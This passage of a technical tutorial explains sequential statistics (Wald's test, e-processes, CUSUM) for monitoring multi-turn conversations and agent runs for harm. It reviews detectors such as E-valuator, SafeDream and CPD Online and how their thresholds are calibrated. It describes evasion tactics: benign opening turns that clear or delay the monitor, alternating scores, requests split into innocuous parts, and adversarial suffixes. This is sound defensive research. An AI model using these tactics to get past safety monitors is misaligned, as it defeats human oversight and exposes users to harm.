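The test can clear a conversation after only four low-scoring turns. In the earlier table of invented score shares, a score of 0.1 or less has a log ratio of −0.69, so four such turns bring the sum to −2.77, below the lower boundary. An attacker could ask four harmless questions first and then continue unmonitored.

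Removing the lower boundary keeps the monitor running, but the attack then has to cancel the negative evidence from the benign opening. Stream C shows this with a simple increment, s_t − 0.3, in place of a log-likelihood ratio:

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

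With a threshold of 0.7, the alarm comes at turn 10, six turns after the onset. The first three attack turns only bring the sum back to 0. If the conversation had started with the attack, the alarm would have come at turn 4.

If benign turns lower the sum by *u* on average and attack turns raise it by *v*, an opening of *m* benign turns adds about *m* × *u*/*v* turns to the delay. In stream C, *u* and *v* are both 0.2, so 30 benign turns would delay detection by 30 attack turns. The running mean's delay also grows in proportion to the length of the opening.

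When a conversation escalates slowly, its low early scores count as negative evidence and delay the alarm. The first four scores of stream D are below 0.3 and lower the sum to −0.5. By turn 10 the sum has risen only to 0.25, and the alarm would come at turn 12 if the ramp continued. Stream B triggers no alarm because its spike raises the sum only from −0.8 to −0.2. CUSUM prevents negative evidence from accumulating by resetting the sum to 0.

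### The one-sided test as an e-process

Wald's test without the lower boundary still has a useful property: a limit on false alarms that holds for conversations of any length. To see why, take the likelihood ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

E_t = e^{S_t}, starting from E_0 = 1

On a benign turn, the expected value of the new factor is 1. Each possible score occurs with probability p(s | benign) and multiplies E_t by p(s | attack)/p(s | benign), so the benign probabilities cancel, leaving the sum of p(s | attack) over all scores, which is 1. With the invented shares in the table, the expected value is 0.80 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.04 × 5 + 0.01 × 10 = 1. Benign conversation therefore leaves E_t unchanged on average, even though most benign turns reduce it.

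An e-value is a nonnegative quantity whose expected value under the hypothesis is at most 1. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) describes the likelihood ratio as the simplest example and shows how to multiply e-values over time. If each new factor has an expected value of at most 1 given everything observed before it, the running product is an e-process. Its expected value under benign use is at most 1 at every turn, and also at a turn that the monitor chooses based on the scores so far.

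That last condition is enough to derive a threshold. Suppose the monitor stops at the first turn with E_t ≥ 1/α, or at the end of the conversation if that never happens. The expected value of E_t at the stop is at most 1. It is at least 1/α in conversations with an alarm and at least 0 in all others, so

1 ≥ P(alarm | benign) × 1/α

and the probability of a false alarm is at most α. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. For α = 1%, the threshold is 100, or log 100 = 4.61 for the running sum. Wald's upper boundary was slightly lower, at 4.50, because he allowed for attacks that the monitor clears by mistake.

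The limit applies to the probability that E_t *ever* reaches 1/α. If the user leaves after four turns or the operator stops monitoring early, the false-alarm rate cannot rise, because stopping can only prevent later crossings. The operator doesn't need to know the conversation's length or correct for checking after every turn, but the maximum rule needs a stricter threshold for longer conversations.

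This protection greatly reduces power in short conversations. With *d* = 1, a benign five-turn conversation sets off a false alarm only about 0.1% of the time, a tenth of the rate the operator allowed. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to use a lower threshold by fixing a maximum length in advance, though false alarms may exceed the allowed rate if monitoring continues past that length. For conversations of at most five turns, a threshold of about 3.2 on the running sum would keep false alarms at 1% and raise power from roughly 20% to about 42%, close to the 46% limit.

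The false-alarm guarantee depends only on the benign distribution. If the operator guesses the wrong attack distribution, the likelihood ratio for each new turn still has an expected value of 1 on benign turns, because any distribution over scores adds up to 1. The monitor loses power, but its false-alarm rate stays within the limit. This helps because benign conversations are plentiful and future attacks are unknown.

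An e-process can also work without a full benign distribution. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) applies Ville's inequality to the weaker hypothesis that the expected risk, given all earlier observations, never exceeds a tolerance. A monitor could likewise assume that the expected score on a benign turn is at most 0.2, whatever came before, and multiply E_t by 1 + 2(s_t − 0.2) at each turn. A score of 0.1 multiplies E_t by 0.8, and a score of 0.5 multiplies it by 1.6. If an attack scored 0.5 on every turn from the first, E_t would pass 100 at turn 10. The method needs no calibrated scores or labeled attacks, but it is slow to detect attacks.

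These guarantees hold only under the hypothesis behind the statistic. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) uses an e-process to decide when a language model can stop reasoning and answer. Ville's inequality limits how often the model stops early when the monitored signal has no systematic drift, but it doesn't limit how often the answer is wrong. A harm monitor's guarantee likewise covers only conversations whose scores follow the assumed benign distribution. The false-alarm rate for users who write violent fiction may be far above the limit.

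### Estimated ratios in E-valuator

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, built a monitor on this theory and tested it on AI agents. They wanted to predict, while an agent was still working, whether its final answer would be wrong. A separate model called a verifier scores the run after every step, with higher scores meaning that success is more likely. The hypothesis to reject is that the run will succeed, so a false alarm means stopping a run that would have produced a correct answer. The statistic is

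M_t = p(s_1, …, s_t | failure) / p(s_1, …, s_t | success)

This is the joint ratio for the whole sequence of scores, so dependence between steps does not invalidate it in principle. Sadhuka and colleagues also cite a theorem that supports using this statistic. Among all e-processes, the true ratio has the highest expected logarithm on failing runs under any stopping rule, so evidence accumulates as fast as possible.

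The true distributions are unknown, so classifiers estimate the ratio. For each step number *t*, a logistic regression predicts success from the first *t* scores. Dividing the predicted odds of failure by the overall odds of failure gives the estimate of M_t. A few hundred labeled runs were enough, although the results varied more with 100.

An estimated ratio isn't an exact e-process, so the threshold 1/α no longer guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most α. Small errors compound over a conversation. If the highest row in the table of invented shares had an estimated ratio of 20 instead of 10, the expected factor per benign turn would be 1.1 instead of 1. Over 20 turns, the expected product would grow to 6.7, and the bound on the false-alarm rate from Ville's inequality would rise from 1% to 6.7%. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore choose the threshold from the scores of held-out successful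 runs.

E-valuator was compared with four alternatives. The raw verifier stops a run when its score, read as a probability of success, falls below α. The calibrated verifier applies the same rule after adjusting the score with isotonic regression. The third method applies E-valuator's threshold procedure directly to the verifier's latest score. The fourth keeps the estimated ratio but uses a randomized form of Ville's threshold, which is lower at the final step.

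Calibration alone can fail badly, as one of their examples shows. Suppose 99% of runs score 0.005 and 1% score 0.5, and both scores are calibrated. About half of all successful runs then have the low score, because low-scoring runs are much more common. A rule that stops every run scoring below 0.01 would stop about half of the successful ones.

The six datasets contained mathematics problems and questions that test knowledge or search. On HotpotQA, where an agent searches for facts and combines them, a target false-alarm rate of 40% gave these results:

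| Method | False-alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Threshold procedure on the latest score | 12% | 36% |
| Estimated ratio with randomized Ville threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Raw verifier | 60% | 84% |

The accumulated ratio improves detection. The method in the second row sets its threshold the same way but doesn't use the ratio, and it caught less than half as many failures. Some of that gap reflects its lower false-alarm rate. The randomized Ville threshold slightly exceeded its target here and also exceeded it on three other datasets, which Sadhuka and colleagues attribute to errors in the estimated ratios. E-valuator stayed within the target on all six datasets.

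E-valuator was usually faster too. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it stopped failing runs after 5.5 steps on average at a target of 30%, compared with at least 6.8 for the alternatives. With early stopping, the agent kept 86% of its original accuracy and used 84% of the tokens. However, many alarms on MATH came right after the first step, so part of the advantage comes from how E-valuator uses a single score rather than from accumulating evidence.

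All of these experiments concern whether an agent succeeds at its task. The verifiers were weak, with AUCs between 0.59 and 0.70, which helps explain why the reported examples use targets of 30% and 40%. Interrupting that many benign conversations would drive users away. Agents that fail at mathematics also don't adapt their steps to avoid the monitor, whereas an attacker might. Sadhuka and colleagues mention the early detection of harmful runs only as a possible future application.

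## CUSUM

The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, keeps the running sum of Wald's test but never lets it fall below zero. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for quality control in factories. According to TU Berlin, the charts then in use flagged single measurements far from the target and were poor at detecting small, lasting shifts. Page's statistic is

G_t = max(0, G_{t−1} + x_t), starting from G_0 = 0

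where x_t is the increment for turn *t*. The monitor raises an alarm at the first turn with G_t ≥ *h*, and it has to store only one number between turns.

### The reference value and the reset

The increment has to be negative on average in benign conversation and positive on average during an attack. Log-likelihood ratios have this property but raw scores don't, so the monitor subtracts a reference value *r* from each turn's score and uses x_t = s_t − r as the increment.

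The reference has to lie between the average benign score and the average attack score. If both kinds of score are normally distributed with the same spread, the log-likelihood ratio is the score's distance from the midpoint of the two averages, multiplied by a constant that only changes the scale of the threshold. The midpoint is therefore the right reference for that pair of averages. Stream C moves from 0.1 to 0.5, which gives a reference of 0.3. The four streams then produce these values of G_t:

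| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

With a threshold of 0.7, CUSUM raises an alarm at turn 7 on stream C and at turn 10 on stream D, delays of 3 and 8 turns. On stream B, the statistic peaks at 0.6, below the threshold, and then falls by 0.2 per turn. Stream A never scores above 0.3, so its statistic stays at zero however long the pattern repeats.

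Without the reset, the same increments and threshold gave alarms at turns 10 and 12. Even if 30 benign turns came before the attack in stream C, CUSUM would still raise its alarm on the fourth attack turn.

A lower reference makes the rule faster but less selective. At 0.2, the rule raises alarms on C and D at turns 6 and 8, but the single spike in B now triggers one too. The 0.3 score in stream A also briefly lifts the statistic to 0.1.

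The reset only removes negative evidence from before the attack, so low scores during the attack still offset high ones. With a reference of 0.3, a user who alternates between scores of 0.5 and 0.1 gains 0.2 on one turn and loses it on the next. An attack whose scores average less than the reference has a negative drift, just as benign conversation does, so CUSUM can miss attacks that split a request into innocuous parts.

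### A search over every possible onset

If the monitor knew that an attack could only have begun at turn *k*, it would add up the increments from turn *k* onward and ignore everything before. It doesn't know *k*, but it can try every value and keep the largest sum. At turn 7 of stream C, the sums are:

| Assumed onset | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum up to turn 7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

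The largest sum is 0.8, which equals G_7, and it belongs to the true onset. G_t always equals the largest sum ending at turn *t*, or zero if all those sums are negative. This is because the best sum ending at turn *t* either extends the best sum ending at turn *t* − 1 or starts at turn *t*, and extending is better whenever the earlier sum is positive. Setting negative totals to zero makes that choice automatically. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) points out that when the increments are log-likelihood ratios, finding the largest sum amounts to inserting the most likely onset into the likelihood ratio.

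The search also estimates when the attack began, as the turn after the statistic's last zero. On stream C the estimate is turn 4, which is correct. On stream D it is turn 6 instead of 2, because the early part of the ramp lies at or below the reference.

CUSUM is also a chain of Wald tests. Each test has an upper boundary of *h* and a lower boundary of zero. When a test ends at the lower boundary, the next begins on the following turn.

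### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Page had no proof that his rule was the best one. In *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, Lorden (1971) considered only rules whose average run length is at least some number γ, and looked for the one with the smallest worst-case expected delay. The worst case covers every possible onset and every possible sequence of scores before it. Lorden showed that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal to first order, which means that the ratio of its delay to the best possible delay approaches 1 as γ grows without limit (*Beyond boundaries*, 2024).

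In *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, Moustakides (1986) proved that the rule is exactly optimal for any γ of at least 1. His proof covers a version that sets negative values to zero just before adding the next increment instead of just after, but with a positive threshold both versions raise alarms at the same turns.

Both theorems assume that scores are independent, with benign scores drawn from one known distribution up to the onset and attack scores from another known distribution afterwards. They also require the increments to be the log-likelihood ratios of those two distributions. Conversations violate all these conditions to some degree because scores cluster, attacks escalate, and the distribution of future attacks is unknown.

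CUSUM takes longest to detect an attack that begins when the statistic is at zero, which is Lorden's worst case. The statistic is always at zero at the start of a conversation, so every attack that begins on turn 1 is an example of this case.

Other rules are optimal under other criteria. *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution*, by Karunamuni and Zhang, describes A. N. Shiryaev's 1963 rule, which assumes that the onset is random, with the same small probability of falling on each new turn. The rule stops when the posterior probability that the change has happened passes a fixed level. Letting the onset probability shrink to zero turns this into the Shiryaev–Roberts rule, according to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012). Its statistic, R_t = (1 + R_{t−1}) × e^{ℓ_t}, adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible onsets, while CUSUM keeps only the largest. After two turns with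 a ratio of 5 each, CUSUM's largest ratio is 25 and R_2 is 25 + 5 = 30. The Shiryaev–Roberts rule is asymptotically optimal under Moshe Pollak's milder criterion, which averages over the scores before the onset instead of assuming the worst ones. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) cites an asymptotic analysis in which CUSUM was faster for changes at the very beginning and Shiryaev–Roberts was faster for late ones. These results slightly favor CUSUM for short conversations, and Shiryaev's original rule for an operator who knows how onsets are distributed.

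### Threshold, run length and delay

The chain of Wald tests makes it easy to see how the threshold controls false alarms when the increments are true log-likelihood ratios. By Ville's inequality, a single test on benign turns reaches *h* with probability at most e^{−h}. The monitor therefore runs at least e^h tests on average before one of them ends in a false alarm. Each test lasts at least one turn, so

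average run length ≥ e^h

Once an attack has started, the statistic rises by the attack drift on an average turn, which gives

delay ≈ h / attack drift

Doubling the threshold doubles the delay but squares the guaranteed run length. This tradeoff is CUSUM's main attraction, and it depends on the increments averaging below zero during benign conversation.

The first relation is a conservative bound. If log-odds are normally distributed and average one standard deviation higher on attack turns than on benign ones, a threshold of 4 guarantees an average of at least 55 benign turns before a false alarm, while the true average is about 340. The attack drift is 0.5 per turn, so the second relation gives a detection delay of 8 turns. The true average is a little over 8 attack turns, including the one that raises the alarm.

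### Five-turn conversations

An average delay of eight turns is not a useful measure for attacks that last only five. The invented score shares used earlier give an attack drift of 0.48, and a threshold of log 100 = 4.61 guarantees an average run length of at least 100 turns. The predicted delay is then between nine and ten turns. An exact calculation over all possible sequences shows that CUSUM raises an alarm in 28% of five-turn attacks and in 0.3% of five-turn benign conversations.

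The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that no rule using the same five scores at that false-alarm rate could catch more than 31%. CUSUM comes close to that limit here, but the theorems don't imply that it must. They rank rules by expected delay in a stream that never ends, so an alarm on turn 12 counts toward that average like any other, even if the conversation stopped on turn 5. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) makes the same objection for any change of limited length: if an alarm is worthless after the change has ended, the classical criteria may be the wrong ones, and the probability of an alarm within the window matters instead.

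The best rule can also depend on the criterion. Xie and colleagues cite a proof that, at a given false-alarm rate, comparing only the latest log-likelihood ratio with a threshold maximizes the chance of an alarm on the turn of onset. In a conversation, this amounts to filtering each turn separately. If the first harmful message is also the one that causes the damage, no rule that accumulates scores across turns has a better chance of catching it on that turn at the same false-alarm rate.

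CUSUM needs far more observations to detect a faint change than a conversation contains. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the mean shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation and CUSUM raises an alarm 60 observations later. That run was lucky, since the first-order formula predicts a delay of 400 observations.

### SafeDream

SafeDream, a detector that Yan and colleagues published with their measure of lead, applies CUSUM to whole turns. Before the model replies, SafeDream runs the conversation so far through Qwen2.5-7B, the language model it protects, and reads the activations at one layer. It condenses them into 69 numbers, five of which measure how far the activations point in directions associated with refusal. A small network converts these numbers into a risk score r_t between 0 and 1. The network was trained to predict the share of three safety classifiers that would flag the model's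 reply at that turn, so r_t roughly forecasts whether the coming reply will be harmful.

The increment is the log-odds of the risk score minus a baseline κ:

G_t = max(0, G_{t−1} + logit(r_t) − κ)

Yan and colleagues set κ to the average log-odds in benign conversations. SafeDream raises an alarm when G_t reaches a threshold *A*. If G_t is below *A* but above a fixed fraction of it, SafeDream simulates what might happen next:

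1. It draws three user messages at random from a pool of recorded attack messages.
2. A second small network predicts how each message would change the 69 numbers, and SafeDream scores every predicted state and continues the CUSUM from its current value.
3. It repeats this for eight attack futures, then for eight benign futures with messages from a benign pool.
4. It subtracts the average final CUSUM value of the benign futures from that of the attack futures, and raises an alarm if the difference is large enough.

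The difference measures how easily attack messages could push the conversation into harm from its current state, which isn't the same as evidence about this user's intentions. A benign conversation on a sensitive topic might be just as easy to push, although the simulation only runs once G_t has risen.

SafeDream's per-turn scores don't meet the assumptions behind CUSUM. Each score depends on the entire conversation so far, so adding them can double-count early evidence. The scores also estimate the chance of a harmful reply rather than a likelihood ratio. The optimality result that Yan and colleagues cite for CUSUM therefore doesn't apply to SafeDream.

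Its measured results are nevertheless strong. The closest competitor is TARS, which retrains the model to reason about safety before answering. Yan and colleagues counted a refusal by the retrained model as an alarm.

| Benchmark | Detector | Recall | False positives | Lead in turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | SafeDream | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 |
| XGuard-Train | TARS | 85.4% | 5.9% | 0.38 |
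| SafeDialBench | SafeDream | 91.8% | 6.6% | 1.20 |
| SafeDialBench | TARS | 81.9% | 5.7% | 0.55 |
| SafeMTData | SafeDream | 89.7% | 8.0% | 1.06 |
| SafeMTData | TARS | 81.4% | 4.2% | 0.31 |

SafeDream raises its warning about one turn before the first harmful reply, at a somewhat higher false-positive rate. Part of its advantage probably comes from training on other conversations in the same benchmarks, while the guardrail classifiers ran with their default settings. The benign conversations were also unusually clean. GPT-4o wrote each one on the same topic as an attack, and the researchers regenerated those flagged by any of the three labeling classifiers. All the experiments used a single protected model.

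### What the ablation can and can't show

Yan and colleagues removed parts of SafeDream one at a time on XGuard-Train:

| Version | Recall | False positives | Lead in turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 |
| Without CUSUM | 93.8% | 13.8% | 1.49 |
| Without imagined futures | 75.4% | 10.2% | 0.53 |
| With attack futures only | 86.2% | 25.6% | 1.01 |

The paper concludes that CUSUM is essential for suppressing false alarms, but its results don't show whether CUSUM is the better rule. The version without CUSUM catches more attacks, catches them earlier and raises more false alarms, as any detector does when its threshold is lowered. A fair comparison would set both versions to the same false-positive rate, for example by lowering the complete system's threshold until it flags 13.8% of benign conversations, as the version without CUSUM does.

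The table doesn't establish whether CUSUM helps SafeDream separate attacks from benign conversations. Recall was 88.7% at 7.9% false positives with CUSUM, and 93.8% at 13.8% without it. As a rough calculation, if final conversation scores are normally distributed with equal spread for attacks and benign conversations, the two averages are 2.62 standard deviations apart with CUSUM and 2.63 without it. The two versions would then separate attacks equally well, and removing CUSUM would have had the same effect as a more lenient threshold. The assumption doesn't fit SafeDream exactly, since a separation of 2.62 implies an AUC of 0.97 and Yan and colleagues report 0.908, so the true comparison could favor either version. They also don't say which rule replaced CUSUM, and a maximum and a running mean would be very different substitutes.

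The row without imagined futures is also odd because its false positive rate rises from 7.9% to 10.2%. Under the alarm rule, imagined futures can only add alarms, so removing them without changing anything else could not raise false positives. Something else must have changed too, perhaps the thresholds or the scorer, which is normally trained partly on imagined futures. The comparison with the version that uses only attack futures is easier to interpret, because that version is worse on all three measures.

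### A baseline with no drift

Yan and colleagues write that G_t stays near zero in benign conversations because each turn's log-odds are close to κ. That would be true if benign log-odds hardly varied. When they do vary, subtracting their average gives increments with zero drift, so G_t wanders up and down. The reset keeps it from falling below zero but doesn't limit how high it rises.

A simple case shows how long it takes to reach a threshold. Suppose every benign turn moves the statistic up or down by 1 with equal probability, and the reset holds it at 0 when it would go below. Let e_j be the expected number of turns to get from level *j* to level *j* + 1. From level 0, half of all turns succeed, so e_0 = 2. From a higher level, half of all turns succeed and the other half lead down to *j* − 1, from where the statistic has to climb two levels:

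e_j = 1 + ½ × (e_{j−1} + e_j), so e_j = e_{j−1} + 2

The steps take 2, 4, 6, … turns, so reaching level *h* takes h × (h + 1) turns. Doubling the threshold from 10 to 20 increases the time to a false alarm from 110 turns to 420, about a factor of four. With a negative drift, the same doubling would square the guaranteed run length.

The next table compares a baseline at the benign average with a baseline half a standard deviation higher, assuming normally distributed log-odds. Attack turns average one standard deviation above benign turns. Thresholds are in standard deviations, and the values are approximate.

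| Threshold | Baseline at the average: turns to a false alarm | Attack turns to an alarm | Baseline half a deviation higher: turns to a false alarm | Attack turns to an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2.7 | 39 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 27 | 4.7 | 340 | 8.3 |
| 8 | 84 | 8.7 | 19,000 | 16 |

The lower baseline detects attacks sooner in every row only because it allows many more false alarms. To reach an average run length of 340 turns, it would need a threshold of about 17 and would take 18 turns to detect an attack, compared with 8.3 turns for the higher baseline.

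Short test conversations hide how often a CUSUM can raise false alarms in longer ones. The dialogues in XGuard-Train average about five turns. SafeDream flags 7.9% of benign conversations. A CUSUM with no benign drift, independent increments and a threshold that gives the same rate on five-turn conversations would flag about 60% of benign conversations with 20 turns and more than 90% of those with 50. A monitor that treated each block of five turns as a separate conversation would flag 28% and 56%. These figures don't predict SafeDream's own rates, because its alarms also depend on the imagined futures, but its experiments included no long benign conversations that could rule out such behavior.

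Extreme scores can make false alarms more likely. Yan and colleagues clip risk scores at one in a million, which allows log-odds as low as −13.8. If nine benign turns in ten have log-odds of −3 and the tenth has −13.8, the average is −4.1. When that average is subtracted from each turn's log-odds, nine turns in ten raise the statistic by about 1.1 and only the occasional extreme score lowers it. A run of ordinary turns can therefore cross the threshold before an extreme score occurs.

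An operator can fix this by raising κ to a point between the benign and attack averages and choosing a new threshold. On five-turn attacks, this barely reduces detection performance, because changing κ shifts the sum of the five increments by a constant that the new threshold can offset.

### CPD Online

*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) applies CUSUM to tokens instead of turns. Its detector, CPD Online, tries to detect the change from a harmful request to an adversarial suffix within a single prompt. An adversarial suffix is a string that an optimization program appends to the request to stop the model from refusing.

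The signal is the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. CPD Online first computes the entropies over the system prompt, the operator's fixed instructions at the start of every conversation, and takes their median and a robust estimate of their spread. For each token of the user's message, it subtracts the median from the entropy, divides by the spread and feeds the result into a CUSUM with a reference value of zero. Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose the threshold on training data, and it is 43.9 in their example plots.

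CPD Online was tested on six open models with 1,012 attacks from five suffix generators and 1,012 benign prompts per model. The benign prompts were chosen to match the more fluent attacks in average perplexity (how improbable the model finds the text), so that a filter on average perplexity would fail. The main competitor was windowed perplexity, which takes the highest average over short blocks of tokens. On F1, which combines precision and recall, CPD Online scored 0.77 to 0.85 depending on the model, and the best window scored 0.74 to 0.83. The two were practically tied on Vicuna-7B.

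In one experiment on LLaMA-2-7B, they kept the signal fixed and changed only the rule, which SafeDream's ablation doesn't do. The alternative was the maximum rule, which takes the highest single-token value.

| Signal | AUC with CUSUM | AUC with the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.878 | 0.706 |
| Improbability of each token | 0.918 | 0.783 |

Because the AUC covers all thresholds, unequal false-positive rates can't explain the difference. For a lasting shift over many tokens, accumulation is clearly better. The second row also suggests that entropy was not the stronger signal. Alshaalan and Rodrigues preferred entropy because the system prompt provides a natural baseline for it.

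On the same model, no alarm on an attack began before the suffix. But 20% of the prompts that triggered an alarm were benign. Together with the F1 score, this implies that CPD Online caught about 84% of attacks and flagged about 22% of benign prompts. That is too many benign prompts to block outright. The researchers also tested CPD Online as a first stage that selects prompts for the slower Llama Guard. In a mostly benign stream of 17,297 prompts, this avoided 34% to 42% of the calls to Llama Guard, depending on its version, with no loss in F1.

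A reference of zero also leaves open whether the statistic drifts upward on benign prompts. If benign entropies were independent and averaged exactly the baseline, the statistic would take about 2,000 tokens to reach the threshold of 43.9, which is longer than most user messages. Yet about 22% of benign prompts crossed it. Neighboring entropies are strongly dependent, and some prompts probably have higher entropy than the system prompt throughout, which gives them a positive drift.

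In the experiments, raising the reference to half a unit lowered F1 on all six models, from 0.77 to 0.71 on Vicuna-7B, although it should help against such prompts. Lowering it to minus half a unit increased F1 on all six, to 0.85 on Vicuna-7B. One possible reason is that typical user messages have lower entropy than the system prompt, in which case most of them have a negative drift even with a reference of zero. Prompts may also be too short for the long-run penalty of a low reference to appear. An operator therefore has to measure the drift on real benign input, because it can't be inferred from a reference of zero alone.

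Alshaalan and Rodrigues do not claim that their detector, CPD Online, is optimal, because entropy is not a log-likelihood ratio and successive tokens are not independent. When they chose the threshold without one family of attack suffixes and then tested on that family, CPD Online lost its advantage over windowed perplexity, which did as well or slightly better.

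## Setting the threshold for a whole conversation

The formulas that link thresholds to false alarms for Wald's test and CUSUM assume known score distributions and independent turns. Real conversations satisfy neither assumption, so an operator has to set the threshold by measuring how high the statistic gets in benign conversations. This works for the maximum, an EWMA, CUSUM or any other running statistic.

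### Calibrating on the highest value

1. Collect benign conversations that played no part in fitting the scorer or the statistic.
2. Run the statistic on each conversation from the first turn to the last.
3. Record its highest value in each conversation.
4. Sort these maxima and set the threshold so that only the permitted share of them exceeds it.

The procedure works because a conversation sets off an alarm at some turn exactly when its highest value reaches the threshold. Each conversation contributes only its maximum, so the strength of the dependence between its turns doesn't matter. With 1,000 benign conversations and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, about ten maxima may reach the threshold.

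If the threshold is the 99th percentile of values pooled from all turns, the false-alarm rate for ten-turn conversations could be anything from 1% to 10%, depending on how the high values cluster. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that collecting more single-turn data doesn't help, because the data measure the wrong quantity.

Dividing the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of turns (the Bonferroni correction) keeps false alarms within the limit but is stricter than necessary. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Jing, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compares it with calibration on the maximum, using a monitor that checks an image generator at each of 18 steps for signs that it is copying a training image. With a target of 5%, Bonferroni thresholds set separately for each step gave false-alarm rates of 1.7% and 2.1% for two statistics,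 while calibration on the maximum gave 5.0% and 4.4%. Both methods caught more than 99% of copies, but calibration on the maximum caught them earlier. The correction is too strict because high values at neighboring steps tend to occur in the same runs.

The monitor also has to run during calibration exactly as it will run live. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that plan machine maintenance. The monitor adds a window of machine data to its history only if the window passes inspection, so earlier decisions affect later ones. When its thresholds were calibrated on separate windows, it flagged an average of 9.8% of healthy windows on machines followed until they failed, against a target of 5%. Thresholds calibrated on whole histories met the target.

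Ties can make a calibrated monitor useless. If 3% of benign conversations reach the highest possible value, the monitor can meet a 1% false-alarm target only by never raising an alarm. *PrefixGuard* (2026) reports this problem for a monitor of AI agents that sorts each run into a small number of risk states. At a 10% target, 25 of 48 test configurations never raised an alarm. Statistics with a cap, such as Corll's formula, can have the same problem.

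### Guarantees from a limited sample

A threshold that 1% of the calibration conversations exceed may have a true false-alarm rate well above or below 1%. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) set each threshold at the 97th percentile of the maxima of only 50 benign streams. The false-alarm rates ranged from 2% to 10% across classifiers. If a threshold is the second-highest of 50 maxima, its true rate lies between 0.7% and 9.1% about 90% of the time. Chance could therefore explain most of the range, although the study didn't test this.

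Conformal risk control corrects for the sample size. Let *n* be the number of benign calibration conversations and *a* the number whose maximum exceeds a candidate threshold. For a target rate ε, the method chooses the lowest threshold with

(a + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε

Suppose the threshold is set so that *a* of the *n* benign calibration conversations have a maximum score above it. If a new benign conversation comes from the same source, its maximum is equally likely to take any rank among the *n* + 1 values. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks among the top *a* + 1, which has probability (*a* + 1)/(*n* + 1). A false-alarm target of 1% therefore requires at least 99 calibration conversations, and with exactly 99, none of them may exceed the threshold.

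This guarantee is an average over the calibration sets an operator might draw. With 99 conversations in each set, 37% of sets give a true false-alarm rate above 1%, and about 5% give a rate above 3%.

A probably-approximately-correct (PAC) threshold protects against an unlucky calibration set. The operator chooses a target rate α and a permitted risk δ that the true rate is higher than α. Sadhuka and colleagues use this procedure in E-valuator, and it applies to any statistic:

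1. Set aside *n* benign conversations and compute the statistic's maximum in each.
2. Sort the maxima from lowest to highest.
3. Find the smallest rank *k* for which a binomial variable with *n* trials and success probability 1 − α is at least *k* with probability δ or less.
4. Use the *k*-th maximum as the threshold, and raise an alarm when the statistic exceeds it.
5. If no such rank exists, set the threshold to infinity, so that the monitor never raises an alarm.

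Step 3 limits the risk of setting the threshold too low. The *k*-th maximum is too low only if at least *k* of the maxima lie below the true (1 − α) quantile. Each maximum lies below it with probability at most 1 − α, so the binomial probability is an upper bound on this risk.

The strictest available threshold is the highest of the *n* maxima. It fails only if all *n* maxima lie below the true quantile, which has probability at most (1 − α)^*n*. Requiring this to be at most δ gives

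n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

| Target false-alarm rate | Conversations needed for conformal risk control | Conversations needed for a PAC threshold, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

These are the smallest samples that give any finite threshold, and that threshold may be too high to catch many attacks. With 1,000 conversations and a 1% target, conformal risk control lets nine maxima exceed the threshold and the PAC procedure lets four. With the conformal threshold, the true rate averages 1.0% and has a 46% chance of exceeding 1%. With the PAC threshold, it averages 0.5% and has a 3% chance of exceeding 1%.

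The conversations also have to be independent. Several attempts at the same task, or many chats from one user, don't count as separate samples. One of Gao's tests, on agents using business software, had only 23 independent benign tasks for calibration. At 95% confidence, even a 10% false-alarm target requires 29, so the procedure set no threshold. Gao reports this as a failure to calibrate, because the resulting false-alarm rate of zero doesn't measure the monitor's quality.

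A third method tries each candidate threshold, calculates an upper confidence bound on its false-alarm rate, and chooses the lowest threshold whose bound meets the target. It gives the same kind of guarantee as the PAC threshold but calculates the bound differently.

### A simple rule against E-valuator

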